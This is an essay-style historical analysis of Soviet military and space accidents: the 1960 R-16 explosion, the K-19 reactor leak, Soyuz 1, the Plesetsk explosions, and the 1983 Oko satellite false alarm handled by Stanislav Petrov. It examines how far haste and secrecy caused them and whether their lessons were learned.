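The thesis is also hard to test because Abiin and colleagues studied a single accident. They did not compare it with a Soviet missile programme that avoided crew deaths under the same political culture, or with a foreign programme that had crew deaths under a different one. Without such a comparison, almost any bad decision could count as evidence of bad values. If the same weakness threatened other space-faring countries, Soviet politics can't be the whole explanation. Titov and Sokolov belonged to the same culture as Nedelin and reportedly objected anyway, but they didn't have the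 power to overrule him.

### Would it have happened without the anniversary?

If nobody had cared about the 7 November deadline, but everything else had been the same until 6 p.m. on 23 October, the faulty panel would still have burst the wrong membranes. The managers would still have had only a day or two to choose between launching the missile and draining it.

Under the original schedule, however, the case for launching would have been much weaker. The month or more that Boltenko allows for preparing a second missile would have ruled out an anniversary launch, but a launch in late November would still have been seven months ahead of the original schedule. Nedelin might still have insisted on repairs, since he had promised Khrushchev a missile and had only one to fly, but Titov and Gerchik's team would have had a better chance of dissuading him. Draining the missile would also have been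 dangerous, because nobody had practised it.

Without the repairs and the improvised plan for the PTR, the engine would probably not have started that evening. The second missile would still have had the wiring fault, but it might never have caused any harm. The commission had ordered the late reset because of stray commands from the panel, and a launch with a working panel may not have needed the reset. A later accident was possible without the anniversary, but its likelihood can't be estimated well.

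A longer schedule from the start might have prevented more. Yangel sent the first missile to the range in September with many known problems, and he would have had less reason to do so if the launch had been due the following July. RussianSpaceWeb also notes that by the last day the crew had to carry out several tests and launch preparations at once. The R-16 was therefore rushed in the strict sense, with merged tests and ignored safety rules. The explosion on 24 October probably would not have happened without the anniversary deadline, but the deadline could not have caused an explosion without the faults in the control system.

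The number of deaths had even less to do with the date. Sending the spectators away would not have delayed the launch at all.

### Did the haste pay?

Leaving the first missile fuelled clearly did not save time in the short term. The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the explosion. If the managers had drained the first missile and Boltenko's minimum of a month was realistic, the second could have flown in late November, about ten weeks earlier. The fire also killed many of the people who knew the missile best, including Konoplev, two of Yangel's deputies, a deputy chief designer of the engine, and Grigoryants, who ran the R-16 tests.

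The accident also delayed the space programme. On 11 October the party leadership had approved a plan to launch the first cosmonaut in December 1960. Many of the same organisations worked on both projects, and Nedelin had chaired both state commissions. More than two weeks passed before active work on the spacecraft resumed, and by then a December flight was unrealistic. Siddiqi considers the original timetable very ambitious, and other technical problems added to the delay.

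The accelerated programme as a whole seems to have saved time. Even after the disaster, the R-16 flew five months before July 1961. According to The Space Review, it entered service on 1 November 1961, only nine months after its first flight. The Soviet Union had deployed 202 R-16s by 1965 and kept the type in service until 1976.

The R-16 was an improvement on the R-7. It could carry a warhead of five or six megatons for 11,000 km and stay fuelled for several days. But the first units, at Yurya in northern Russia, kept their missiles in hangars. Crews had to roll each one out, raise it and fill its tanks in the open, where an attack could easily destroy it. From 1963 some R-16s went into silos, but these had to be close together to share a fuelling system, so one American missile could threaten a whole group.

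The R-16 was also inaccurate, and half of its warheads would land more than 2.7 km from the target. If the misses followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, about 9% would land within 1 km. A warhead of several megatons could still destroy a city after missing by 2.7 km, but the R-16 was a poor weapon against hardened missile silos.

In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the ratio of American to Soviet nuclear missiles at ten to one. The best argument for the haste is that even a few missiles able to reach American cities might have discouraged an attack. But the R-16s in hangars were easy to destroy before launch, and they were too few to change the ratio much. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where a missile division had 24 launchers ready to fire by 27 October. Historians often explain this gamble partly by the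 Soviet shortage of ICBMs, which the R-16 had not yet ended.

If the R-16 had first flown in July 1961 and then taken the same nine months to enter service, it would have been ready around April 1962. That would still have been six months before the Cuban crisis, although fewer missiles would have been in place when the crisis began.

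## Did other Soviet accidents come from haste or from secrecy?

Haste contributed to at least one other fatal Soviet accident, the crash of the Soyuz 1 spacecraft in April 1967, and probably to the deaths on the submarine K-19 in July 1961. Haste is a poor explanation for the explosion that killed 48 people at the Plesetsk launch site in 1980, which investigators eventually linked to a change of solder. The published evidence is too limited to show whether haste contributed to two smaller accidents, in 1963 and 1973. Secrecy does not seem to have caused any of these accidents directly, but it made them harder to learn from.

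### The K-19 submarine

K-19 was the first of the Hotel class of nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines. Its missiles could fly only about 560 km, so it had to get close to an enemy coast to fire them. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *The Widowmaker*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, workers at Severodvinsk on the White Sea laid down the hull on 17 October 1958 and launched it less than six months later. The navy commissioned K-19 on 12 November 1960.

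K-19 had problems before its first long voyage. War History Online's *The Soviet ‘Hiroshima’ Submarine That Inspired Harrison Ford’s ‘K-19’* describes a bent control rod, which helps regulate the reactor, and flooding during sea trials. The rubber coating also came off the hull, and workers had to replace all of it. In February 1961 one of the reactors lost pressure for unexplained reasons. War History Online dates the commissioning to 30 April 1961. If that is correct, the navy accepted K-19 after this warning.

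The most dangerous fault on K-19 may have come from the first pressure test of its reactor. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, compared Russian and Western reports of 61 events and warned that some of the information might be wrong. In one version of the story, the gauges did not work during the test, and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres, twice the design limit. This permanently deformed the pipes and probably damaged their joints. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not tell his superiors, so nobody repaired them.

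Awesome Stories, an educational website, instead blames a welder who ignored safety procedures. But it gets the type of reactor wrong, so its version deserves less weight.

At about four in the morning on 4 July 1961, K-19 was taking part in an exercise in the North Atlantic when the crew noticed falling pressure in one of its two reactors. The captain kept going at full speed. A pipe had cracked in the system that pressurised the cooling water to keep it liquid at around 300°C. As the pressure fell, the water boiled, and the control system shut the reactor down.

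A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in the fuel is still decaying. Ølgaard puts this heat at 6 to 7% of the earlier power at first, falling to about 0.5% after a day. In K-19's damaged reactor, that meant at least 2 megawatts, the heat of a thousand electric kettles, and the fuel reached 800°C.

K-19 had no working backup cooling system. According to some of Ølgaard's sources, the builders left it out because it would have delayed the submarine, and because people thought it important to get experience with the new type. Another claimed that K-19 had a backup but it failed.

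The crew had to build a cooling system within a few hours. They took pipes from the weapons systems, connected them to the drinking water supply and welded them in the reactor room. Teams of three worked there for five to ten minutes at a time, wearing gas masks and raincoats. The repair worked, but seven of the men died of radiation sickness within ten days and an officer died three months later. U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005) also gives eight deaths. Higher figures probably include people who died later. One of Ølgaard's Western sources gives 22 deaths within two years, and another gives 30 in all. Bivens (1993), in *Submarine Crew's Bravery, Sacrifice Told After 3 Decades*, wrote that the captain, Nikolai Zateyev, had sent 22 volunteers to their deaths.

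None of these accounts identifies who set K-19's completion date. In his memoir, quoted in Awesome Stories' *The K-19*, Zateyev blames the pace of the whole submarine programme. He had argued that the shipyards should perfect one or two experimental submarines before starting series production. "We continued building ships that were not combat worthy," he wrote. Zateyev had a motive to blame the builders, since he was probably the captain who had kept quiet about the pressure test.

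Both complaints could be true. The unreported test or bad welding would explain the crack even if the builders had not been rushed. With a working backup, the crew would not have had to weld in the reactor room. If the builders left it out to save time, haste caused the deaths even though it did not cause the leak.

### Soyuz 1

Soyuz 1 was a spacecraft, not a weapon, but the same industry built it and a state commission approved its launch. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over Korolev's design bureau after Korolev died in 1966, planned to launch two crewed spacecraft on successive days and dock them in orbit. Two cosmonauts would then climb from one to the other.

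The first three uncrewed Soyuz flights had all gone badly. The first failed to point correctly for re-entry in November 1966 and was destroyed. The second exploded on the launch pad in December and destroyed it. Searchers recovered the third from the bottom of a lake in February 1967, with a hole in its heat shield.

*Fifty years later*, Siddiqi's reconstruction in The Space Review from flight recordings, diaries and memoirs, treats a fully successful automated flight as a basic requirement of the early space race. Mishin's bureau had not achieved one with Soyuz, but it skipped the obvious next step, another uncrewed test.

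The political reasons for flying were strong. The Soviet Union had not sent anybody into space for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. May Day was approaching, and November would bring the 50th anniversary of the revolution. Brezhnev, by now the Soviet leader, was about to meet his allies at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* cites at least one Russian source claiming that Dmitry Ustinov, the party official in charge of the space programme, had pressed Mishin to fly on the eve of that meeting. Amusing Planet's *Vladimir Komarov* (2021) quotes Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who helped design the heat shield, recalling that the party ordered the launch although the bureau's managers knew they needed more time.

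In 1990 Mishin defended the Soyuz launch, which he had recommended himself. He complained that officials had always hurried his engineers, but denied that this had led to mistakes. He said that nobody in charge of a Soyuz system would have approved the flight without being certain that the system worked.

When Mishin asked the designers of each system for their opinion, most of them also wanted to go straight to a crewed flight. The main dissenter was Ivan Prudnikov, a department head who thought the improved heat shield needed more testing.

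Ustinov is also said to have threatened to strip the pilot, Vladimir Komarov, of his decorations and rank unless he agreed to fly, but RussianSpaceWeb found the story hard to corroborate. Mishin's notes show that Komarov pressed for crewed flights on 17 January 1967, and Mishin's deputy Chertok heard similar impatience from Yuri Gagarin, the backup pilot. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* points out that both men had come through the very risky Vostok programme. But Komarov was speaking before the spacecraft from the third test flight came back with a hole in it, so the notes don't show what he thought by April.

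Soyuz 1 took off early on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, an orientation sensor stopped working, and the managers cancelled the second launch. Komarov brought the spacecraft out of orbit the next day. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled out the main one, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

Ustinov then headed the inquiry, although he was one of the people who had wanted the launch. According to The Space Review, the inquiry's experts blamed the shape of the parachute container. When the lid came off at high altitude, the pressure inside the container dropped while the cabin around it was still at sea-level pressure. The difference squeezed the container's walls inwards onto the tightly packed parachute.

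None of the three uncrewed flight attempts could have revealed this. One spacecraft broke up before it could land and another never took off. In the third, the hole let the pressure equalise. The parachute had also passed at least four drop tests, which the investigators attributed to chance. That is possible, since a parachute that jams one time in four would pass four independent drops about 32% of the time.

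Chertok later published a different explanation, which had circulated among the engineers for years. In this account, the factory had baked the heat-resistant coating onto the capsules before the covers for the parachute containers were ready, so resin left the inside of the containers rough and sticky. Some factory workers angrily rejected this, and Mishin believed for years that somebody had packed the parachute wrongly.

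On either of the first two explanations, one more uncrewed flight with an intact heat shield would probably have exposed the fault. The second Soyuz had the same fault, so the failed solar panel on the first may have saved the three cosmonauts due to fly on the second. Haste explains Soyuz 1 better than it explains the R-16, because Mishin's bureau skipped a general test that could have revealed the fault even if nobody suspected the parachute. More time would have helped Yangel's engineers only if they had thought of the right test.

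At least three people objected to the launch at various meetings and were outvoted, but according to Siddiqi, even they never considered that the parachute might fail. They were Prudnikov, Anatoly Kirillov, who was a deputy chief of the launch site, and General Mrykin, whose cigarette break had saved Yangel in 1960.

### The memo listing 203 faults

A more dramatic version of the story is popular online. According to Amusing Planet, Soyuz 1 had 203 structural problems, which Gagarin described in a ten-page memo. He gave the memo to Venyamin Russayev, a friend in the KGB, who tried to pass it up to the leadership. Everyone who read it supposedly lost his job, was demoted or ended up in Siberia.

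IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space* traces the number to *Starman*, Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony's biography of Gagarin, and calls the claims heavily disputed. Russayev is the book's only source for its new material. According to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*, historians had never heard of him, and Doran and Bizony may not have interviewed him themselves.

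Other parts of the same account are wrong. In the book, Gagarin demands a spacesuit before the launch, but Soyuz crews did not wear spacesuits until after 1971. The book also describes the Soviet premier weeping over the radio to Komarov, but that conversation does not appear in the flight transcripts.

The documented number of faults is lower. On 14 April 1967, nine days before the launch, the technical chiefs told the state commission about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, according to The Space Review. The faults affected the telemetry, communications and orientation systems, among others. The commission decided to start fuelling anyway.

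Mishin telephoned Ustinov and Brezhnev later that day, and Ustinov sounded anxious. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident but there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object". The people who approved the flight knew without a smuggled memo that Soyuz had faults.

### A silo fire and two explosions at Plesetsk

On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the R-16 disaster, a fatal fire broke out at Baikonur in a silo for the R-9A, a version of Korolev's rival to the R-16. The Space Review's history of the R-16 mentions a second fatal accident on that date but gives neither a cause nor a death toll. The R-9 used liquid oxygen, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, so a fire could have started without any deadline, and the shared date is not evidence that there was one.

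According to RussianSpaceWeb, a Kosmos-3M, a small space launcher, exploded in 1973 at Plesetsk, the main launch site in northern Russia, killing nine people. They are buried in the nearby town of Mirny. This is also too little information to tell whether anyone had been in a hurry.

The explosion of 18 March 1980 is much better documented. A Vostok-2M, a space launcher descended from the R-7, blew up at Plesetsk while the crew was fuelling it. WordDisk's *Vostok (rocket family)* gives 48 deaths, and Oberg gives 50. According to the encyclopaedia article *1980 Plesetsk launch pad disaster*, the official investigators blamed the crew, concluding that material soaked in liquid oxygen had caught fire because of "unauthorized actions" by one of the men.

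People who knew the rocket doubted this. In 1981, another crew at Plesetsk narrowly escaped a similar explosion, on 23 June according to RussianSpaceWeb or 23 July according to the encyclopaedia article. This time the investigators had an intact rocket, and they found a dangerous material in the hydrogen peroxide filters, though RussianSpaceWeb describes the part as a valve.

Rockets of the R-7 family use concentrated hydrogen peroxide to drive the pumps that feed their engines. Peroxide normally breaks down slowly into water and oxygen, giving off heat. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, can turn it into hot steam and oxygen almost at once. The rockets do this in a chamber built for the purpose.

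In a filter the same reaction is disastrous, because the heat makes the remaining peroxide break down faster, the pressure rises, and the oxygen feeds any fire. The filters originally contained a tin-based solder, but at some point the manufacturer changed to a lead-based one, and the lead catalysed the reaction.

The investigators could not confirm which type of filter was on the rocket that exploded in 1980. The solder is the likely but unproven cause, though it fits the near-repeat much better than one man's misconduct does.

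There is little sign of haste in this case. Rockets of this family had been flying for more than 20 years, and none of these accounts mentions a deadline. Presumably nobody tested the new solder in contact with peroxide, but an engineer with plenty of time could also have skipped that test, because a change of solder looks trivial. The crew had no means of seeing the fault, so they could not have stopped the launch because of it.

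The first inquiry left crews in danger, because they went on fuelling rockets for at least 15 months without knowing about the filters. Its finding may have been an honest mistake, since the fire destroyed much of the evidence. But the men it blamed could not defend themselves, and blaming them spared the factory. The accident was also secret, so no journalist or outside engineer could challenge the finding.

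### How the government hid the R-16 explosion

On 26 October 1960, Soviet newspapers printed a short statement that Marshal Nedelin had died in an air crash, without mentioning any other victims. Officials advised the relatives of the dead to tell the same story, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Even at Tyuratam, which was closed to outsiders, the grave had no memorial for three years.

The secrecy also affected the survivors' treatment. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned them, and gave in only after the doctors had asked several times. Nobody has shown that the delay killed any of the patients.

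Foreigners learned the main facts fairly quickly. On 8 December 1960, about six weeks after the explosion, the Italian news agency Continentale reported that Nedelin had died in a "catastrophic explosion" at a missile site with 100 other people. The Washington Post recalled that report in 1965. Continentale's figure was close to the best modern estimate of 92 deaths, and far more accurate than Penkovsky's 300.

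American intelligence also had photographs. A reconnaissance satellite passed over Tyuratam a few weeks after the explosion, and two decades later an officer told Oberg that the scorched area was "tremendous". The United States did not disclose the pictures. By October 1965 the CIA had connected the explosion with the R-16.

Oberg, an independent researcher, argued in a 1981 book that the rocket had been bound for Mars. The theory was reasonable, since two Mars launches had failed on 10 and 14 October 1960, Soviet teams usually prepared three vehicles for a major project, and the planets were moving out of position. But some of the evidence did not fit. The ships that tracked the Mars launches had turned for home before the explosion, and the Mars pad was in use again five weeks later. Reports also linked the explosion to Yangel, who had nothing to do with the Mars rockets. By 1988, Oberg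 had doubts about the theory.

The Soviet public was not told about the accident until April 1989, when *Ogonyok* published an article by Aleksandr Bolotin, a young officer at the cosmodrome. In 1965, the same magazine had printed a photograph of an R-16 launch on its back cover, and the CIA had used it to estimate the missile's size.

In April 1990 Soviet television broadcast what seemed to be film of the explosion, without identifying it. By then some evidence had been permanently lost. According to Oberg, the cosmodrome's museum staff had regularly received orders to destroy records of accidents.

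The navy was just as secretive about K-19. Zateyev remembered that on 27 September 1961 the surviving crew received an official diagnosis of "asthenic vegetative syndrome". According to Awesome Stories, the authorities did not allow doctors to diagnose radiation sickness. The medical service therefore could not count the cases, which is one reason the later deaths are so uncertain.

It is unclear how much Western governments knew. The Cryptologic Almanac states that the accident went undetected at the time. Ølgaard cites raw Western intelligence reports of a leak on a Hotel-class submarine, but does not date them, so they may have arrived later.

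Mikhail Gorbachev said that all information about K-19 had been secret until 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006). Disclosure remained incomplete after that. Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that when it asked the Russian navy about its submarine accidents, the navy's commander admitted only to K-19. Ølgaard had already found credible evidence of 35 Soviet and Russian events on nuclear ships.

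### Did the lessons travel?

News of the R-16 explosion must have spread inside the missile industry, whatever the newspapers printed. The 17 civilians on the first list of the dead came from seven organisations, in cities including Moscow and Kyiv, and their colleagues would have noticed their absence. It is much less clear whether the technical findings spread too. The investigating commission asked for better safety measures, but the published accounts do not show which rules changed or whether other bureaus received them. At Plesetsk in 1980, 48 people were still close enough to a rocket to die during fuelling, but some of them needed to be there, so the number does not prove that anybody was ignoring the rules.

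The best evidence of learning concerns the bureaus that had the accidents. After Soyuz 1, engineers enlarged the parachute container, made it conical and polished its inside walls. They also added a separate system for releasing the small parachute and began photographing the packing. Polishing would also have dealt with the sticky resin, the unofficial explanation for the accident, so the engineers may have fixed that problem under the official remedy without acknowledging it.

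Some people were punished for the failure. Fedor Tkachev, chief designer of the parachute system, lost his job in 1968 after two more parachutes failed in tests. Pavel Tsybin, responsible for ground testing, lost his post as Mishin's deputy although he had not worked directly on the preparations for Soyuz 1. Ustinov and Mishin kept their posts. Engineers who saw this had a good reason not to share a theory about sticky containers.

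The navy seems to have learned more slowly. On 13 October 1960, according to Russian accounts that Ølgaard collected, a leak on the nuclear submarine K-8 forced the crew to shut down the reactor. One source claimed they rigged up an emergency water supply to cool it. Thirteen men received high doses of radiation. If the date is right, the navy knew nine months before the K-19 accident that a crew might have to improvise reactor cooling at sea. Western sources put the K-8 accident in September 1961, after the K-19 accident, in which case it could not have served as a warning.

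Another of Ølgaard's cases resembles the wrong verdict at Plesetsk. In February 1965 workers at Severodvinsk were refuelling the submarine K-11 when they lifted the reactor lid too far. This pulled up the control rods and started an uncontrolled chain reaction. One Western source claimed that the same thing had happened a few days earlier, and that the experts had studied it, reached the wrong conclusion and had the lid lifted again. Ølgaard lists four more Soviet accidents with uncontrolled chain reactions between 1968 and 1985. He knew of none in Western navies, though he warned that more Western accidents might be missing from his list.

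Personal memories of earlier accidents sometimes guided engineers better than any official finding. After the failed Soyuz launch of December 1966, Arkady Ostashev, one of Mishin's deputies, proposed draining the hydrogen peroxide from the spacecraft's tanks on the pad. His brother Yevgeny had died beside the R-16 after managers refused to drain it. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Kirillov and Boris Dorofeev, another of Mishin's deputies, argued for leaving the peroxide on board to save time. Four months later, Kirillov was among those who objected to launching Komarov.

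Russia does not launch rockets from Baikonur on 24 October, a custom that The Space Review traces to the fatal accidents of 1960 and 1963.

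## Why did the Soviet early-warning system raise a false alarm in 1983?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre falsely reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The satellite warning system, Oko ("eye"), had probably picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, and its software had classified the light as rocket exhaust. Oko is the Soviet case closest to military AI because its software judged whether an attack was under way, although programmers wrote the software's rules by hand instead of training it on data. Haste is a weak explanation for the failure, because Oko was years late and the published accounts mention no test that its builders skipped to meet a deadline.

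### How Oko looked for missiles

Soviet ground radars could not detect American warheads until they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership about 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that detected the launch could extend this to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

A burning rocket motor gives off a lot of infrared light, but so do sunlit ground and clouds. Anatoly Savin's design bureau, which led the work on Oko, dealt with this by making the satellites look sideways. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the geometry. Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it from about 600 km above the Earth to nearly 40,000 km and back, twice a day. Near the top of the orbit, it saw the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the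 Earth's disc. A missile climbing from one of those fields would soon appear above the edge, against black space.

A satellite had this view for only about six hours a day, so a continuous watch required at least four. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several could watch the same fields at once. If direct sunlight or a reflection from clouds blinded one satellite, another might still detect a launch. The designers therefore knew years before the alarm that reflections could be a problem, but they seem to have worried mainly that light would hide a launch, rather than be mistaken for one as it was in 1983.

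The satellites sent their pictures to Serpukhov-15, a closed site about 70 km south-west of Moscow. A computer there processed the signals to detect launches and graded the threat, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers could check separately by looking at the wide view of the Earth from smaller telescopes on each satellite.

### Did anyone rush Oko into service?

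In 1972, Soviet industry presented a draft design for the full early-warning system, with both radars and satellites. The military accepted the satellite part for limited combat duty in 1978, when no more than two satellites were working at any time. Their orbits did not let them see the operational American bases, and they were probably watching test launches from California instead. Podvig suspects that only the ground centre actually began work in 1978.

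In early 1981, controllers moved the satellites into position to watch the bases. By mid-1982 seven were working, enough for a continuous watch, and that December the military formally accepted Oko and put it on full combat duty.

The hardware had been very unreliable. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

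The most direct evidence about the schedule comes from the recollections of Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defence and space-defence troops, in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility", 2019), a memorial volume compiled by A. F. Pozdeev. Votintsev writes that the programme missed its deadlines mainly because of the software and the unreliable early satellites. He also admits that Oko's capabilities were unsatisfactory when it went on duty.

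Forden and colleagues come closest to alleging haste. They write that the investigators tried to blame human error "rather than admit that the hardware had been rushed into service". It is unclear whether this was their own judgement or Petrov's, and they identify neither a deadline nor a missing test. Podvig, one of the three co-authors, did not repeat the claim in his much longer history two years later.

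Although the programme was late, the military did not rush the end of it. It waited until it had enough satellites for continuous coverage, and then for about another six months. Votintsev recalls that, after long and expensive trials, the military also did not accept into service the over-the-horizon radars included in the same early-warning plan. These radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches thousands of kilometres away. The military did put one, in the Far East, on combat duty in June 1982, although the radar could reliably detect American launches only in favourable atmospheric conditions.

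Oko is therefore better described as a system that the military accepted with known faults than as a rushed programme. The accounts do not explain why the military accepted it. One plausible reason is that Oko mainly had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, so officers who expected hundreds of missiles might tolerate a system that sometimes misjudged a few points of light.

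More testing might not have exposed the fault. If Forden and colleagues are right about the cause, the fault appeared only when clouds were in the right place and the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up, as they do near the autumn equinox. By December 1982 the satellites had watched the real bases through only two autumns, and another year of trials would have added one more. The engineers could have found the fault sooner by feeding the software artificial signals that imitated reflections, but only if they already suspected the problem.

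### The night of 25–26 September

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15 that night. According to Votintsev, he was deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms and programs. A Time article in the AI Incident Database reports that he had also helped design and install the facility.

The computer first reported one launch. A few minutes later it reported four more and raised the warning to "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. Major General Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel in the defence ministry directorate that had ordered the system, remembered the message as one of "the highest degree of danger". This grade probably described the size of the apparent attack, not how likely the computer was to be right.

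Petrov reported to the early-warning army's command centre that the alarm was false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists several reasons for his judgement:

- The operators could not see a launch in the visual picture.
- Petrov did not expect the United States to attack without warning, even in a tense year.
- If it did attack, he expected it to use far more than five missiles.
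- The system was new, and people already knew that it raised false alarms.

Ground radars could not have helped Petrov much at first, because they would have detected a missile only in the second half of its flight. Popular accounts often add that the radars detected nothing, and Physics Today mentions this alongside Petrov's doubts about the satellites. But Petrov told the news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two minutes. If so, the lack of a radar detection was not evidence either way when he made the call, although it would have supported him a quarter of an hour later.

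His distrust of a new system was reasonable even though the crew had found no fault. Suppose Oko raised one serious false alarm a year, and the chance of a surprise American attack in any year was 1 in 100. Even if Oko detected every real attack, about 99% of its serious alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but most alarms from any warning system would be false if the event it was built to detect were much rarer than its false alarms. The small number of missiles reported made a real attack even less likely.

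Sources disagree on whether Petrov was supposed to make this judgement at all. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Russian research institute, argues that his duty was only to pass on the alarm for a higher centre to analyse. But Major General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the unit and arrived after Petrov's call, told Votintsev that Petrov and the crew had acted correctly under their instructions. Sobinov's account deserves more weight because he was there, though he had a reason to defend his own men.

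### What went wrong with the software

The investigators had little to examine because the failure had happened on a satellite in orbit. Gavrilin points out that they had no wreckage or witnesses, as investigators of an air crash would, and were lucky to have any recorded data.

Investigators concluded that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues gave a more detailed explanation after reconstructing the view from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on duty. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. That night the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were lined up so that high clouds could act like mirrors. The satellite viewed the fields at a grazing angle, which was supposed to reduce background light by making it pass through more of the atmosphere.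 But high clouds sit above much of that air, so their reflections would have been far brighter than the designers expected. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, and they had no record of the clouds. Votintsev's explanation is slightly different: programmers had not finished the software for periods of increased solar activity. He also dates the alarm to July, when the equinox explanation would not work. Sobinov remembers the night of 25–26 September, and most other accounts agree with him, so Votintsev probably misremembered the month, but all the accounts blame the Sun and the software.

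A second satellite with a different view might have exposed the mistake. Seven satellites watching for six hours each provide 42 hours of coverage a day, an average of fewer than two satellites at a time. One replacement launched in 1983 had self-destructed by August, and another never reached its working orbit. It is not known whether a second satellite could see Montana when the alarm sounded.

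### The inquiry and the repairs

Savin, who designed the system, and Votintsev, who commanded the troops operating it, both helped decide who was to blame for the alarm, so they had a stake in the answer. Votintsev writes that General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff chaired the commission, with Savin and himself as deputies. Gavrilin names the deputy defence minister Vitaly Shabanov as chairman, but agrees that Votintsev led the group at Serpukhov-15.

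Gavrilin describes three days and nights of argument. Votintsev and his officers blamed the designers and the ministry that had ordered the system, while the designers' representatives tried to blame the crew. Gavrilin feared that whoever argued best would win and that nobody would find the real cause. He was not neutral either, because he represented the ordering directorate.

Dmitry Ustinov, who had led the inquiry into Soyuz 1 and was now defence minister, accepted the commission's report without asking questions or disciplining anyone. Votintsev thought Ustinov did so because he knew and trusted the chief designers.

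In 1984 the Soviet Union improved the system by stationing an early-warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, in an orbit that kept it above the same point on the Earth. It could watch the American missile fields continuously from a different direction than the existing satellites, so a reflection was unlikely to look like a launch from both directions at once. Forden and colleagues treat this as a response to the alarm, and also mention later changes to the hardware and software. But the Soviet Union had tried such an orbit in 1975 and registered this position in 1981, so the alarm can at most have sped up an existing plan.

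A more thorough solution was a satellite that could detect a missile against the background of the Earth's surface. The government had ordered one in September 1979, but problems with Oko delayed the work, and the first reached orbit only in February 1991.

### What happened to Petrov

Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. Gavrilin's account partly supports him, because it confirms that the designers' side wanted to blame the crew. But Sobinov remembers that Votintsev made no criticism that night and later praised Petrov's conduct.

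The reason Petrov left the army is less certain. A PIR Center article notes that he gave several explanations over the years, including his wife's health, an incomplete logbook and the search for a scapegoat. It claims the army really discharged him for talking about the incident without permission, but offers no document to support this. It also credits Votintsev, not Petrov, with first making the story public in 1993.

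Foreign organisations later gave Petrov awards, including the Dresden Prize in 2013. When a Time reporter brought up his heroism in 2015, he replied, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job."

### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Podvig thinks that the usual version of the story exaggerates the danger by assuming that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff ranked above Serpukhov-15, and Podvig found no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the alarm as real.

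Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, several steps remained before a launch. The duty officer would have arranged a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have sent a "preliminary command", which allowed a launch order to pass through the communication system but did not launch anything. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had chosen to retaliate only after an attack, partly because their radars gave too little warning to do anything else.

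Accounts differ on how far up this chain the alarm got. Podvig thinks it went automatically to the General Staff and that Petrov's correction followed. Gavrilin writes that it never reached the country's main command posts, and *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, gives the same account. Retired general Vasily Lata told PIR Center that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. His claim is hard to reconcile with the satellites' formal acceptance nine months earlier, but if he is right, the danger was even smaller.

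The best argument for Petrov's importance is that people may not follow written procedures in a real crisis. Podvig acknowledges that Soviet forces were technically able to launch on warning alone, and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews. A preliminary command in the autumn of 1983 would have been dangerous in itself. Petrov was also one of the few people who could compare the computer's assessment with the satellite image, so his superiors would have found the alarm harder to dismiss if he had confirmed it. He made a serious mistake by his superiors much less likely, though he probably did not prevent a war single-handedly.

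Other officers had stopped false alarms before. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm went all the way to the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the reported missiles were due to land. That July, a radar program reported a real Chinese test as an attack on the Soviet Union because its programmers had simplified the border to save computer memory. The program corrected the error after 25 seconds. American systems also raised false alarms, including those discussed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

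People did not always catch errors either. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Staff at all but one centre recognised the mistake, and those at the other put their unit on alert.

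## Does Russia still declare missiles ready before they are tested?

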